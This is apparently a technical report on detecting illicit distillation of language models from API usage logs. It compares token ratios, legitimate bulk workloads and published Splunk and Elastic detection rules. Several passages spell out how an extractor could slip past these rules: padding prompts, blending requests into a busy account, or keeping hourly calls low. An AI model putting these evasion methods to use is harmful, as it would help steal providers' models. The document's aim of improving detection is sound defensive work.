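A few customers send most of the requests on some services. Xiang and colleagues counted 2,412 clients (users or applications) for one of Alibaba's models, and 29 of them sent 90% of the requests. The model received 767 million requests in a month, so if those 29 clients kept the same share throughout, they averaged about 790,000 requests a day each. A distiller collecting 100,000 answers over a month needs about 3,300 a day.

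The share of traffic that comes from the heaviest users varies between services. Among 25,913 clients of Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 service, the top 10 sent half of the requests. Nixon and colleagues found that most Chutes users sent relatively few requests to a small number of models, while a few users sent very many requests to a wide range of models. They suggest that these heavy users could be automated applications, resellers or programs that pick a model for each task.

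Lengths also differ between customers. On Chutes, most users' prompts were longer than the responses they received, judging by medians, but the spread was wide and some models regularly produced more text than they received. Of the three popular models Nixon and colleagues highlighted, DeepSeek R1 had the highest ratio of output to input, and MiniMax-M2.5, which customers used heavily for coding, had the lowest.

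Xiang and colleagues followed some of the largest clients over 48 hours. The clients' request rates rose and fell, but their other characteristics, including request and response lengths, were mostly stable. A sudden rise in one client's total output is therefore fairly ordinary, while a change in its response lengths may deserve more attention. Two days is too short to show how long that stability lasts.

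Average input and output lengths across a service change within a day. One Alibaba model's average output was up to 1.46 times as long at some hours as at others, and another's average input varied by a factor of 1.63. A third model's average input rose by 13% between midnight and the afternoon while its average output fell by 18%, which reduced the ratio of output to input by about 27%.

The changes are larger over a year. The median response on Chutes fell from a few hundred tokens to under 100, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 dominated the early months, but traffic later spread across newer models and a growing number of less common ones.

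This is consistent with the longer average responses on OpenRouter, because the two studies cover different services and mostly different periods, and short calls from agents can reduce the median while a few long responses keep the average high. On Chutes, though, a detector's baseline for normal output from April 2025 would have been a poor fit for traffic in April 2026.

Legitimate traffic also comes in bursts. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded 10.31 million requests to OpenAI's models on Azure over 213 days, through one regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Chat traffic followed the working week, but API traffic came in irregular bursts, probably because programs sent much of it. On Chutes, about half of all repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one. No person types that fast, so evidence that a program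 is sending the requests does little to distinguish extraction from legitimate use.

### Workloads that set off false alarms

The twelve workloads below can make a legitimate account look like an extractor's. "Growth" here means a sharp rise above the customer's own past use.

| Workload | What it tends to raise | Records that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | Response length and ratio | The length requested in the prompt, and the finished documents |
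| Code generation | Response length, or total input when an agent does the work | The name of the coding tool, and the history of changes to the code |
| Translation | Response length and total output | Source files of similar length and the list of target languages |
| Transcription | Response length and total output, and the ratio if the log omits audio | The duration of the recordings |
| Summarising large documents | Total input, while the ratio falls | The list of documents |
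| Synthetic data generation | Any of the four: length, ratio, total output and growth | A project approval that states the size and use of the dataset |
| Permitted distillation | Any of the four | A licence or agreement covering the model and the account |
| Evaluation runs | Total output and growth, plus length with reasoning models | The name of the benchmark and its number of questions |
| One-off batch jobs | Total output and growth | The job's identifier and the planned number of records |
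| Retries | Requests and total input, sometimes total output | Error codes, timeouts and duplicate requests |
| Repetition loops | Response length and ratio | A stop reason showing the output limit, and repeated text |
| Runaway agents | Total input, total output and growth | The session's identifier and repeated actions |

Writing produces the most extreme output-to-input ratios of any everyday use. Feng and colleagues give the example of a request for a 10,000-word essay on the history of climate science. The prompt is about 15 tokens long and the essay about 13,000, a ratio of almost 900, or 18 times the estimate for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. Programmers can get a similar ratio by describing a program in a sentence and asking for all of it at once, but the ratio falls below 0.01 when an agent writes the same program in many small steps.

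A translation is usually about as long as the original, so its ratio of output to input tokens stays near 1, apart from differences in how many tokens each language needs. The total output can still be large. Translating a 100,000-word novel takes about 130,000 output tokens, slightly more than the run that extracted the Harry Potter book used, and a publisher translating 100 such novels would need about 13 million.

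For transcription, the ratio of output to input tokens depends on how the log counts audio. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 output tokens. If the log counts only the text of the prompt, a 30-token instruction gives a ratio of 400. If it also counts the audio as input tokens, the ratio could range from modest to very low.

Summarising produces far fewer output tokens than input tokens. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) uses a set of scientific articles that average 6,989 tokens, with abstracts that average 370. Generating those abstracts would give an output-to-input ratio of 0.053, almost the same as for someone distilling a model's ability to summarise long documents. A customer who summarises a whole archive could match that distiller in every count.

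### Batch jobs and evaluations

Some customers send almost nothing for months and then process everything they have. Labelling 16,316 maintenance records in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) took 70 million input tokens and 12.9 million output tokens. The ratio of output to input was 0.18 overall, but it was 1.6 in one task, writing detailed lists of candidate labels, where output made up 61.8% of the tokens. An account used only for this job would go from zero to tens of millions of tokens and back to zero.

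Bulk jobs produce more output when they involve reasoning. *BatchGen* (2026) describes two common request shapes in bulk processing: 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens for summarising, and the reverse for reasoning. A batch of 6,000 reasoning requests therefore produces 48 million output tokens, four for every input token. That is nearly as many as 100,000 short answers for distillation would produce, from about a seventeenth as many requests.

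How a program divides up its work can affect token use as much as the amount of work does. In the comparison of predictions from online behaviour, one method used 8.79 million input tokens and 1.78 million output tokens on 80 browsing sessions. Two summary-based methods combined used 1.35 million and 0.20 million on the same sessions. A company that switched between the first method and the other two could see its output change about ninefold while doing the same task.

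Evaluation runs are harder to tell from distillation. They measure how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, often before a company decides which model to buy. For part of one such project, *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports about 161,500 responses from 13 leading models on 10 datasets, using 1.03 billion input and output tokens. That averages roughly 12,400 requests and 79 million tokens per model. API charges totaled about $2,770.

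A new customer running a benchmark evaluation may send thousands of difficult questions on many subjects, collect all the answers, and leave. A distiller might do the same. The provider can check whether the questions come from a published benchmark and whether the number of requests matches the benchmark's size. A match suggests an evaluation but does not prove it, since a distiller could also want answers to benchmark questions.

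### Faults

Programs commonly resend failed requests, which can raise request volume without anyone intending it. In the Azure traffic that Wang and colleagues studied, more than 5% of requests to ChatGPT's conversation service failed. At a 5% failure rate, resending every failed request until it succeeds adds only about 5% to the number of requests. These retries add no output, because the failed requests in their log have a response length of zero.

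Timeouts can add much more output. Suppose a program gives up on any response that takes longer than 60 seconds and retries, making up to five attempts in total. In Zhu and colleagues' trace, the median Claude call produced about 47 tokens a second. At that speed, any response longer than about 2,800 tokens would time out. If the service finishes the abandoned responses, it may generate each long answer five times without the customer receiving it. The usage record would show a surge made up entirely of long responses.

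A repetition loop occurs when a model gets stuck repeating the same words or lines until it reaches its output limit. *CASTILLO* (2025), a dataset of response lengths from 13 open models, contains cases of partial text degeneration, a breakdown in quality that includes such loops. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, one loop can produce more output than the whole Harry Potter run. The stop reason will show that the response hit the limit, and if the provider is allowed to read the text, a quick look should show whether it is a loop.

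An agent can also fail to stop. If it keeps retrying a broken test, it might call the model thousands of times overnight. In Zhu and colleagues' trace, generating a response took 11.5 seconds on average, and carrying out the resulting actions took 16.8 seconds, which allows about 3,050 calls a day. At the trace's average input and output per call, a runaway agent would use about 470 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens in a day. The output matches that of a distiller collecting 100,000 short answers over a month, but the ratio of output to input tokens is only 0.0034.

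A long session is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The median session in the trace had 15 calls in which the agent continued by itself, but 1% of sessions had more than 1,107. Repeated actions whose results don't change would be a better sign of a fault.

### Synthetic data and permitted distillation

Something in the requests or the customer's records can, in principle, distinguish each of these workloads from extraction. Synthetic data generation and permitted distillation are harder to distinguish because their requests can be identical to those an illicit distiller would send.

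Synthetic data is material that a model writes on request, such as invented customer complaints for testing help-desk software. Some customers train their own models on it. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes Alpaca, a well-known set of short instructions and answers, as a synthetic dataset generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its prompts average 18 tokens and its answers 60, according to the study that used the scientific articles. At those lengths, 50,000 examples contain only 3 million output tokens, and the ratio of output to input tokens is 3.3.

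Reasoning datasets are far larger. OpenThoughts-114K has about 114,000 examples, and developers use such datasets to train smaller models to reason. At the median length that Feng and colleagues measured, 114,000 responses would take about 630 million output tokens. The true total could well be higher, because a few very long responses tend to raise the average above the median. An illicit collection of 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 500 million tokens, so generating a dataset that people openly download and build on would produce the sort of volume that a detector would treat as serious.

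Adding more volume statistics doesn't help distinguish a licensed distiller from an unlicensed one, since the two can match in all of them and the only dependable difference is whether the distiller is authorised.

Authorisation depends on the contract and on what the customer does with the outputs. Some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) have licences that allow distillation, while commercial terms commonly restrict using outputs to build a competing model. Under such a restriction, a company may be allowed to use 50 million tokens of output to train a classifier that sorts its own support tickets, but not to use the same tokens to train a general assistant that it plans to sell.

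A customer might truthfully describe the data it generates as test material, and a different team might train a model on that data a year later. The provider can't detect the later use from its API log.

A useful record of permission should name the account and the models, and state the purpose, the expected number of tokens and the end date. An agreement for 50 million tokens doesn't explain the use of 500 million, nor does one for an older model explain a sudden move to the newest. Sales or legal staff normally hold these details, so an analyst who sees only token counts may investigate a customer whose contract allows all of that usage.

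A customer's explanation is worth asking for, but it is weaker evidence than an agreement signed before the traffic began, because a dishonest customer can also claim to be generating test data.

### Product descriptions and a distiller

In this example, three customers each spread their requests evenly over 30 days, using 200-token prompts and receiving outputs that average 500 tokens. The first is a small online shop that requests one description for each of its 3,000 products. The second is an online marketplace that does the same for 100,000 products. Both sellers' prompts contain standing instructions and a few facts about the item. The third customer is distilling the model and sends 100,000 questions on many subjects.

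| | Small shop | Marketplace | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens | 600,000 | 20 million | 20 million |
| Output tokens | 1.5 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Output tokens per day | 50,000 | 1.67 million | 1.67 million |
| Output-to-input ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A rule that flags any ratio above 2 catches the shop, the marketplace and the distiller, but raising the threshold to 3 catches none of them. The ratio is about 35 times the Chutes average, but it gives no reason to suspect the distiller more than the shop. Total output works better, since a limit of 10 million tokens a month would flag the distiller and the marketplace but not the shop.

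Growth in output volume doesn't distinguish the marketplace from the distiller either. If each had been receiving 200,000 output tokens a day for other work, both would now receive about 1.87 million, more than nine times as much.

The spread of response lengths might help distinguish a marketplace generating product descriptions from a customer distilling the model. Descriptions written to a template could nearly all fall between 400 and 600 tokens, while answers to a distiller's varied questions could follow something closer to the exponential distribution that Xiang and colleagues found. With an average of 500 tokens, half of those answers would be shorter than about 350, and one in a hundred would be longer than 2,300. But a busy help desk would also produce the wider spread, so a narrow spread might suggest that the marketplace is legitimate, while a wide one might be only weak evidence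 of distillation.

A marketplace that requests 100,000 product descriptions can best show that its use is legitimate with evidence from outside the token log. It has a catalogue with one entry for each request, and it can point to the pages where the descriptions appear. Even this evidence would not distinguish it from a distiller that used a real catalogue to collect training examples for a rival description-writing tool. The prompts, answers and counts could be the same in both cases, and the provider would have to find out whether anyone had trained a model on the results.

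## How to compute the output-to-input ratio, and what it hides

For one request, the output-to-input ratio is the number of output tokens divided by the number of input tokens. A 200-token prompt with a 500-token answer has a ratio of 2.5. For a window of many requests, a detector can either divide total output by total input (the ratio of the sums) or average the ratios of the individual requests (the mean of the ratios). The two results can differ greatly, even for only five requests.

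| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay from a one-line prompt | 10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Chat question | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Chat question late in a conversation | 1,600 | 200 | 0.125 |
| Summary of a document | 8,000 | 400 | 0.05 |
| One step by a coding agent | 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 |
| All five | 30,010 | 3,000 | 0.10 |

The ratio of the sums is 0.10. The mean of the ratios is 40, and nearly all of it comes from the essay. If the user had asked for the essay in 20 tokens instead of 10, the mean would have been 20, while the ratio of the sums would still have been 0.10. The mean is not much use for detection because adding a few words to one prompt can halve it.

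The usual fix is to take the logarithm of each ratio before averaging. In base 10, the five values range from 2.3 for the essay to −2 for the agent. Their average is −0.44, which converts back to a ratio of 0.36. Doubling the length of the essay prompt now lowers the result only to 0.32. Logarithms also make the scale symmetric around 0, so a request with twice as much output as input scores 0.3 and one with half as much scores −0.3. The plain ratio puts every input-heavy request between 0 and 1.

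The logarithm of the output-to-input ratio is undefined when a response has no output, so a detector can add one token to both counts first. Empty responses occur in legitimate use. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how customers can load a prompt into the cache ahead of time by setting the output limit to zero. The service then returns an empty response, with a stop reason indicating that it reached the limit.

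### What counts as input and output

Deciding which tokens to count is harder than calculating the ratio. Most applications add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the user types. If a user asks a 50-token question and gets a 300-token answer, the ratio is 6, but including a 2,000-token system prompt in the input lowers it to about 0.15. Anthropic also bills descriptions of the tools a model may use as input. Documents that an application retrieves and inserts into the prompt lower the ratio too, and the user may never see them.

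Tool results are counted less consistently. Google's usage record has separate fields for the prompt and for tool results that go back to the model. Suppose a user sends 50 tokens, a tool fetches a 10,000-token web page, and the model writes 1,000 tokens about it. The ratio is 20 if the detector uses only the prompt field and about 0.1 if it adds the tool results.

Conversation history makes an even larger difference. In the Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the totals imply that each follow-up request contained only about seven tokens of new text. If only new text counted as input, the run would have had about 3,000 input tokens instead of 29 million, and a ratio of roughly 35 instead of 0.004. If requests can be grouped by conversation, a detector can estimate the new text in each one by subtracting the previous request's input and reply from the current input. This might help distinguish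 book extraction from coding agents, whose requests keep adding new files and test results.

Reasoning tokens complicate that subtraction because providers handle them differently. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, earlier prompts and answers carry over to the next turn of a conversation, but reasoning tokens do not. Anthropic's recent models keep earlier reasoning by default, and it counts as input when the service reads it from the cache, so the same tokens can count as output on one turn and as input on later ones.

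Cached input can distort the ratio most, because Anthropic's "input_tokens" field leaves it out. In Anthropic's example, a customer sends 50 new tokens after 100,000 cached ones. The field shows 50, although the model processed 100,050. With a 500-token answer, the ratio would be 10 by the field and 0.005 by the true total. A sample record on the same page doesn't fit this definition, because its "input_tokens" figure equals the sum of its two cached figures. It is therefore worth checking a few real records before relying on either reading.

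AWS also keeps cache reads and writes in separate fields of Bedrock's log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to models, specifies that the input count should include cached tokens. Companies that follow it can at least compare ratios across providers.

The ratio also depends on whether image tokens count as input. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports sending a picture with a short prompt, and the service counted the two together as 1,107 input tokens. The visible answer was 1,193 tokens, for a ratio of 1.1. If the text of the prompt was 20 tokens, counting only the text as input would give a ratio of about 60.

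The same record listed a total of 4,598 tokens, 2,298 more than the input and output fields combined. The customer believed these were reasoning tokens, which an outdated version of Google's software did not display. Another post, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, includes a record with 15 tokens in, 18 out and 175 in total. Counting the unexplained 142 tokens as output would raise the ratio from 1.2 to 10.7. Subtracting the input and output fields from the total is a simple way to find such gaps.

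OpenAI's sample record has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them reasoning. The ratio is 15.8 for all billed output but 2.2 for the 162 non-reasoning tokens. Anthropic's billing is harder to reconcile with the text a customer receives because, according to its *Extended thinking*, some models return a summary of their reasoning while the customer pays for the full version. The delivered text is then longer than the final answer but usually much shorter than the billed output.

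Some APIs can also return several answers to one prompt. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* describes an output count that adds up all of them. If a customer gets eight 500-token answers to a 200-token prompt, the ratio is 20 with one request but 2.5 with eight, even though the amount of text returned is the same.

### One request, three ratios

The example request in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* had 2,500 input tokens, of which 2,000 were cached, and 3,300 output tokens, of which 3,000 were reasoning tokens. Computing its ratio from each provider's main input and output fields shows the combined effect of these choices.

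| Fields | Output counted | Input counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3,300 | 2,500 | 1.32 |
| Anthropic | 3,300 | 500 | 6.6 |
| Google | 300 | 2,500 | 0.12 |

The highest ratio is 55 times the lowest. The calculation assumes that all three services split the text into the same number of tokens, which in practice they don't, and that the customer doesn't cache the 500 new tokens.

For detecting extraction, the best numerator is probably the text the customer received, including any visible reasoning. The denominator should be all input, including cached tokens and tool results, because that total is the easiest to keep consistent. For long conversations, a second ratio that counts only new input is also useful. A company has to use the same definitions for the baseline and for new traffic. If it turns on caching and still counts only Anthropic's "input_tokens" field, every ratio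 will jump even though customers' behavior hasn't changed.

### The producer-consumer ratio

Network security has had a version of this measure for more than a decade. Bullard and Gerth (2014), in *PCR*, proposed the producer-consumer ratio for describing how a computer uses a network:

(bytes sent − bytes received) / (bytes sent + bytes received)

Carter Bullard, who ran the network-monitoring company QoSient, and John Gerth of Stanford University presented the measure in January 2014 at FloCon, a network security conference. CERT's *FloCon 2014 Collection* (2014) lists their talk under a slightly longer title. A computer that only sends data scores 1, and one that only receives it scores −1. Sending email scores about 0.4. Ordinary web browsing scores about −0.5, which means the computer receives about three times as much data as it sends. Bullard and Gerth also had to decide what to count,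 and they left out packet headers and retransmitted data.

If the provider is the sender and *R* is the output-to-input ratio, the formula becomes (*R* − 1)/(*R* + 1). The Chutes average of 0.07 converts to −0.87, and the estimated ratio of 50 for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT to 0.96. The formula is equivalent to tanh(½ ln *R*), which maps the log ratio to a range between −1 and 1. This keeps one short prompt from inflating an average without limit, but it also makes very high ratios hard to tell apart. The essay on climate science, with a ratio near 900, scores 0.998.

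Bullard and Gerth argued that data theft shows up as a change of role, when a computer that normally consumes data starts producing it. In *normalized appbyte ratio for producer/consumer relationship*, Bullard (2013) had scored about a million successful lookups that one computer sent to a domain name server, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Every score was between −0.91 and −0.16, so a positive score would have been a good reason to investigate. In a separate list of computers on Bullard's own network, one that had sent two packets and received no reply scored 1, the maximum. Bullard suggested also requiring a minimum amount of data, which would help with ten-token prompts too.

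In *ABRatio question* (Bullard, 2013), a user named Craig Merchant points out that many small downloads could hide one large upload in an average, and asks about weighting each connection by its size. Weighting by total bytes gives the same result as adding up all the traffic and computing the ratio once. Similarly, weighting output-to-input ratios by input tokens gives the ratio of the sums. Bullard recommends keeping the unusual connection separate. If a computer's web traffic normally scores about −0.90 and one transfer scores 0.46, an analyst should look at that transfer.

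A small test supports the idea. *Detecting Data Staging & Exfil Using the Producer-Consumer Ratio* (2016) used traffic from a lab of about 40 computers, with and without a simulated attack. The computer that sent stolen data to the internet shifted the most towards producing, though only modestly because the stolen file was small. That computer had first collected the data from others inside the network, so combining internal and external traffic would have made the two transfers largely cancel out. The test covered only one lab and one attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works in a large company.

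Mixing traffic can hide distillation in the same way. An account's coding agent might use 470 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens a day. If someone with access to the account also uses 200-token prompts to collect about 3,300 answers a day, each 5,000 tokens long, daily output rises to about 18 million tokens. The overall ratio is still only 0.04, below the Chutes average. But that is more than eleven times the account's baseline, so comparing the ratio with the account's past would reveal the change, and calculating a separate ratio for each application would reveal it more clearly.

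Security teams still use the network measure. MITRE's *Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis* recommends building a baseline for each computer over a few hours, a day or a week. In *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026), the balance of traffic in each direction helped distinguish file uploads from web browsing even inside an anonymity network, where connection length was less informative. The measure was already producing false alarms in 2013. QoSient's overall score turned positive at times that year, which Bullard and Gerth traced entirely to a background program for Apple's iCloud.

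On an inference API, a change of role is a reason to ask what the customer is working on, but it is much weaker evidence of theft than it would be on an office network. An office computer usually has little reason to send out more than it takes in, while a generative API exists to produce text, and some customers put in very little. A customer who switches from summarising articles to writing essays can move from about −0.9 to nearly 1 without doing anything wrong. The data leaving an office computer is also often a file that someone wanted to keep private, whereas most of what a model generates is new text that the customer has paid for.

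### Other measures of volume

Several simpler measures avoid dividing by the prompt at all.

| Measure | Calculation | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Tokens in one response | Long reasoning, or a large document copied at once | Extraction in ordinary-sized replies |
| Closeness to the limit | Response length divided by the output limit | Programs that repeatedly take all the text a request allows | Extraction under a generous limit |
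| Daily output | All output tokens in a day | Large collections, whatever the prompts look like | Single books, small training sets and extraction inside a very busy account |
| Growth | Today's output divided by the usual daily output | A sudden collection through a quiet account | Slow increases and accounts with no history |
| New output | Share of the text that the account has not received before | Collections of varied text, as opposed to retries and loops | Small collections, and the difference between an extractor and an honest writer |

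Response length is the easiest measure to use because it needs one number from one log entry. Splunk's published detection rule *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* uses it and ignores the prompt.

Checking how close replies come to their token limit could catch the Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the average reply used 98% of the limit. A rule on length would miss that run. In the Gemini run the figure was only about 31%, so this check would have missed the same book there. The measure also depends on a limit that the customer sets, so a classifier with three-token labels and a three-token limit would score 100% on every request.

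Daily output needs to be broken down by identity. AWS's ready-made Bedrock dashboards show daily token counts for each model, which could reveal a change but not who caused it.

The growth multiple is most sensitive for small accounts, where increases matter least. An account that goes from 200 output tokens a day to 5,000 has grown 25-fold, but 5,000 tokens is too few to be a concern. An account that already receives 100 million a day would grow by only 17% if someone used it to collect another 17 million a day for distillation. Checking the absolute increase in tokens as well as the multiple helps in both cases.

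A detector could measure new output by splitting each response into overlapping 50-token sequences and counting those that haven't already appeared in that account's responses. If a program retries the same request five times and gets the same 3,000-token answer, the total is 15,000 tokens but only 3,000 are new. A repetition loop would produce even less new text relative to its length. The measure mainly removes false alarms caused by this kind of repetition. It can't separate extraction from legitimate bulk work, since a translated novel is just as new as a set of training examples. It also loses the main advantage of token counts, because the provider has to process the text and keep some record of it. Small changes in wording can also make a repeated answer look new.

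### Padding

Adding text to a prompt lowers the ratio even if the answer stays the same. With *I* tokens of original input, *O* tokens of output and *P* tokens of added text, the ratio falls from *O*/*I* to *O*/(*I* + *P*). A distiller who collects 100,000 answers of 500 tokens with 200-token prompts has a ratio of 2.5. Adding 2,000 tokens to each prompt lowers it to 0.23, because total input rises from 20 million to 220 million tokens while total output stays at 50 million. A company can also lower its ratio unintentionally by adding its style guide to every prompt.

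Padding prompts can make some rules more likely to fire. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* flags accounts with both large prompts and large responses, so it misses a distiller who sends short prompts but might catch one who pads them.

Overhead can distort the network measure in the same way. Lalwani's *Detecting Multithreaded Exfiltration in Zeek* describes a test at Salesforce in which a program sent data out over many small connections. Each connection began with the receiving server sending back a large security certificate. The producer-consumer ratio was −0.33, meaning the computer losing the data received about twice as many bytes as it sent. Salesforce's detector instead added up the bytes sent over more than 300 connections and raised an alarm.

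An extractor can therefore evade a rule based only on the ratio by sending extra input. Total output doesn't have this weakness, but it doesn't show whether 50 million tokens came from short questions or long documents. Some network tools already use both kinds of measure. One package for Zeek, an open-source network monitor, combines the producer-consumer ratio with a separate score for the number of bytes sent.

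## Published detection rules, worked through with numbers

Splunk and Elastic sell software that collects a company's logs and searches them for signs of attack. Both publish detection rules in full, including one each for unusual token use on Bedrock, so anyone can calculate what a rule would do with an hour of traffic. By that calculation, both Bedrock rules flag a lot of ordinary work and miss several kinds of extraction they might be expected to catch.

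### A baseline of one hour

Splunk created its rule in July 2026. It reads the log entries for Claude models and works through them as follows:

1. Take the number of output tokens from the stored copy of each response.
2. For each identity, calculate the number of calls and the mean, maximum and standard deviation of those token counts.
3. If there is no standard deviation, use zero.
4. Add two standard deviations to the mean to get the identity's threshold.
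5. List every identity whose longest response is above its threshold, with the longest first.

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. According to Splunk's *Quick Reference for SPL2 stats and charting functions*, the function in this rule returns the sample version, which divides the sum of squared distances by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of values.

The search runs at the start of every hour and covers the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so the 15:00 run reads entries from 13:50 to 14:50. The query calculates the mean and standard deviation only from that hour's traffic, including the response being tested, although Splunk describes this as a comparison with the identity's "own historical baseline".

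An account's reply lengths can therefore change sharply without triggering the rule. Suppose its replies usually have about 200 tokens, and in one hour it receives sixty replies of exactly 5,000 tokens. The mean for that hour is 5,000 and the standard deviation is zero, so the threshold is also 5,000 and no reply exceeds it. A comparison with the previous week would have shown a 25-fold increase.

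### Why five calls are never enough

Including the suspicious response in its own baseline also limits how unusual it can look. Suppose an identity makes *n* calls, all the responses but one have the same length, and the remaining one is longer by *d* tokens. The long response raises the mean by *d*/*n*, so it lies *d*(*n* − 1)/*n* above the mean. The sample standard deviation works out at *d*/√*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives

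(*n* − 1)/√*n*

standard deviations, however large *d* is. No other set of lengths can put the longest response further out, because variation among the other responses only adds to the standard deviation.

With five calls, a reply can be at most 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, and with six, at most 2.04. The rule requires more than 2, so it can never flag an identity with five or fewer calls in the hour. Suppose four replies have 300 tokens each and the fifth has 128,000, the longest reply most models can produce. The mean is 25,840 and the threshold is about 140,000, so the rule does not flag the fifth reply.

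With a sixth call, the rule can flag an identity over a single extra token if the other five replies are the same length. For example, five replies of 300 tokens and one of 301 give a threshold of 300.98, which the 301-token reply exceeds.

Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would exempt more identities, because no value in a sample of ten or fewer can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, according to the website Statistics By Jim.

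The same effect can hide extraction in a busy hour. If an identity receives 99 replies of 300 tokens and one of 5,000, the threshold is 1,287 and the rule flags the long reply. If it receives 80 replies of 300 tokens and 20 of 5,000, the threshold rises to about 5,020 and the rule flags nothing, although the long replies contain four-fifths of the output. With two fixed lengths, the rule never flags the long replies once they make up a fifth of all replies.

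The rule would probably have missed the Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet too. Replies in that run averaged about 245 tokens and could not exceed 250, so the rule could have flagged an hour with that average only if the standard deviation was below 2.5 tokens.

### How many harmless identities the rule flags

For identities with many calls, the trouble is the number of false alarms. Assume first that response lengths are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose true mean and standard deviation are known. Each response then has a 2.28% chance of being more than two standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one of *n* responses is that long is

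1 − 0.9772<sup>*n*</sup>

This comes to 50% for 30 calls and 90% for 100. Even without unusual activity, the longest of 100 responses will almost certainly be well above average.

Real response lengths rarely follow a normal distribution. An exponential distribution fitted the response lengths of most models that Xiang and colleagues studied, and its standard deviation equals its mean. The threshold is then three times the mean, and 5.0% of responses exceed it.

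A lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the length is normally distributed, is another common choice for skewed data. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the 99th percentile of length is about ten times the median, which is between the 8.4 for ShareGPT and the 13 for WildChat. The standard deviation of the lengths is 1.31 times their mean, so the threshold is 3.62 times the mean, or 5.97 times the median. About 3.7% of responses are longer than that.

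| Calls in the hour | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 40% | 31% |
| 30 | 50% | 78% | 68% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |

The percentages are the shares of harmless identities that would have at least one response above the threshold if the true mean and standard deviation were known. The rule has to estimate both from that hour's traffic. If response lengths are normally distributed, estimating them lowers the rate when there are few calls, to about 12% for 10 calls, but makes little difference for 30.

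Estimating the threshold from a small sample tends to raise the share of responses flagged when lengths are skewed. For example, 30 responses spaced evenly through the lognormal distribution, with a median of 300 tokens, have a mean of about 478 and a standard deviation of about 527. The threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, is then roughly 1,530 tokens, and the longest response, at about 2,520, is far above it. The true mean and standard deviation would give a threshold of 1,791, but a sample of 30 usually lacks the rare, very long responses that raise the true standard deviation. The rates in the lognormal column are therefore probably too low.

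A distiller who spreads 100,000 requests over 30 days makes about 139 an hour. With normal lengths, the rule would flag this account in about 96% of hours. It would flag the online marketplace from the earlier example just as often if its descriptions varied in the same way, so a flag on either account is almost no evidence of distillation.

Extending the search to 30 days would give the rule more history to compare against, but it would also increase *n*. With 1,000 calls, nearly every identity would be flagged under any of the three distributions. Using three standard deviations instead of two would reduce the share of identities flagged at 100 calls from 90% to 13% for normal lengths, but only from 98% to 84% for lognormal ones.

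Grubbs' test, a standard statistical test for outliers, uses the same quantity, the distance of the most extreme value from the sample mean in standard deviations. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the test's cut-off depends on the sample size. For a 5% false-alarm rate when testing for unusually large values, the cut-off is about 2.7 standard deviations with 30 responses and 3.2 with 100, but only if response lengths are normally distributed.

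### What happens after a flag

Splunk ships the rule switched off. Once a company turns it on, each flag adds 20 points to the identity's risk score rather than raising its own alert. Splunk labels a score of 20 "Info", the lowest of its five levels.

The points accumulate, and one of Splunk's default rules acts when an identity's total exceeds 100 within 24 hours. Five flags total exactly 100, so it takes six flags to trigger the rule.

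An employee who makes 30 calls an hour for eight hours, with a 50% chance of a flag each hour, has about a 14% chance of reaching six points. At 100 calls an hour, the chance is 96%. A service account that makes 30 calls an hour around the clock has a chance of more than 99%. These figures assume that the hours are independent, no other rule adds points and nobody has adjusted the scores. The low score protects occasional users but does very little for programs that run continuously.

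Splunk's note on false positives lists identities with few past calls, summaries of large documents, and automated pipelines whose output varies. The arithmetic fits the pipelines well but mostly contradicts the point about few past calls, because the rule exempts identities with five or fewer calls and the false positive rate generally rises with the number of calls.

Soto warns in *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* that service accounts and agents may flood detections with noise. Soto recommends treating these accounts and agents differently from people, who tend to keep regular hours and use a narrower set of tools, and calls the detections "a starting point".

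Soto also notes that Bedrock can log a streamed response, which is sent in small pieces as the model generates it, as a list of those pieces. The output count is then in a different place from the one the rule reads. Claude Code and many agent frameworks commonly stream, so the rule may miss their responses altogether unless the company changes the query. Bedrock's entries also have a separate output count outside the stored response, which another Splunk rule, *AWS Bedrock Claude Cross Region Possible Inference Abuse*, uses.

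That second rule also calculates the output-to-input ratio, but only to display it. It selects requests that had at least 2,000 input tokens and that AWS processed in a different region from the one where they arrived. A distiller's 200-token prompts would therefore never appear, whatever their ratio. The displayed ratio is rounded to two decimal places, so the Harry Potter run's 0.004 would show as zero.

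A third rule, Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts*, pools an hour's prompts from all identities. It flags each prompt whose length is more than one standard deviation above the mean and over 1,000 tokens. If prompt lengths are normally distributed, about 16% of prompts meet the first condition.

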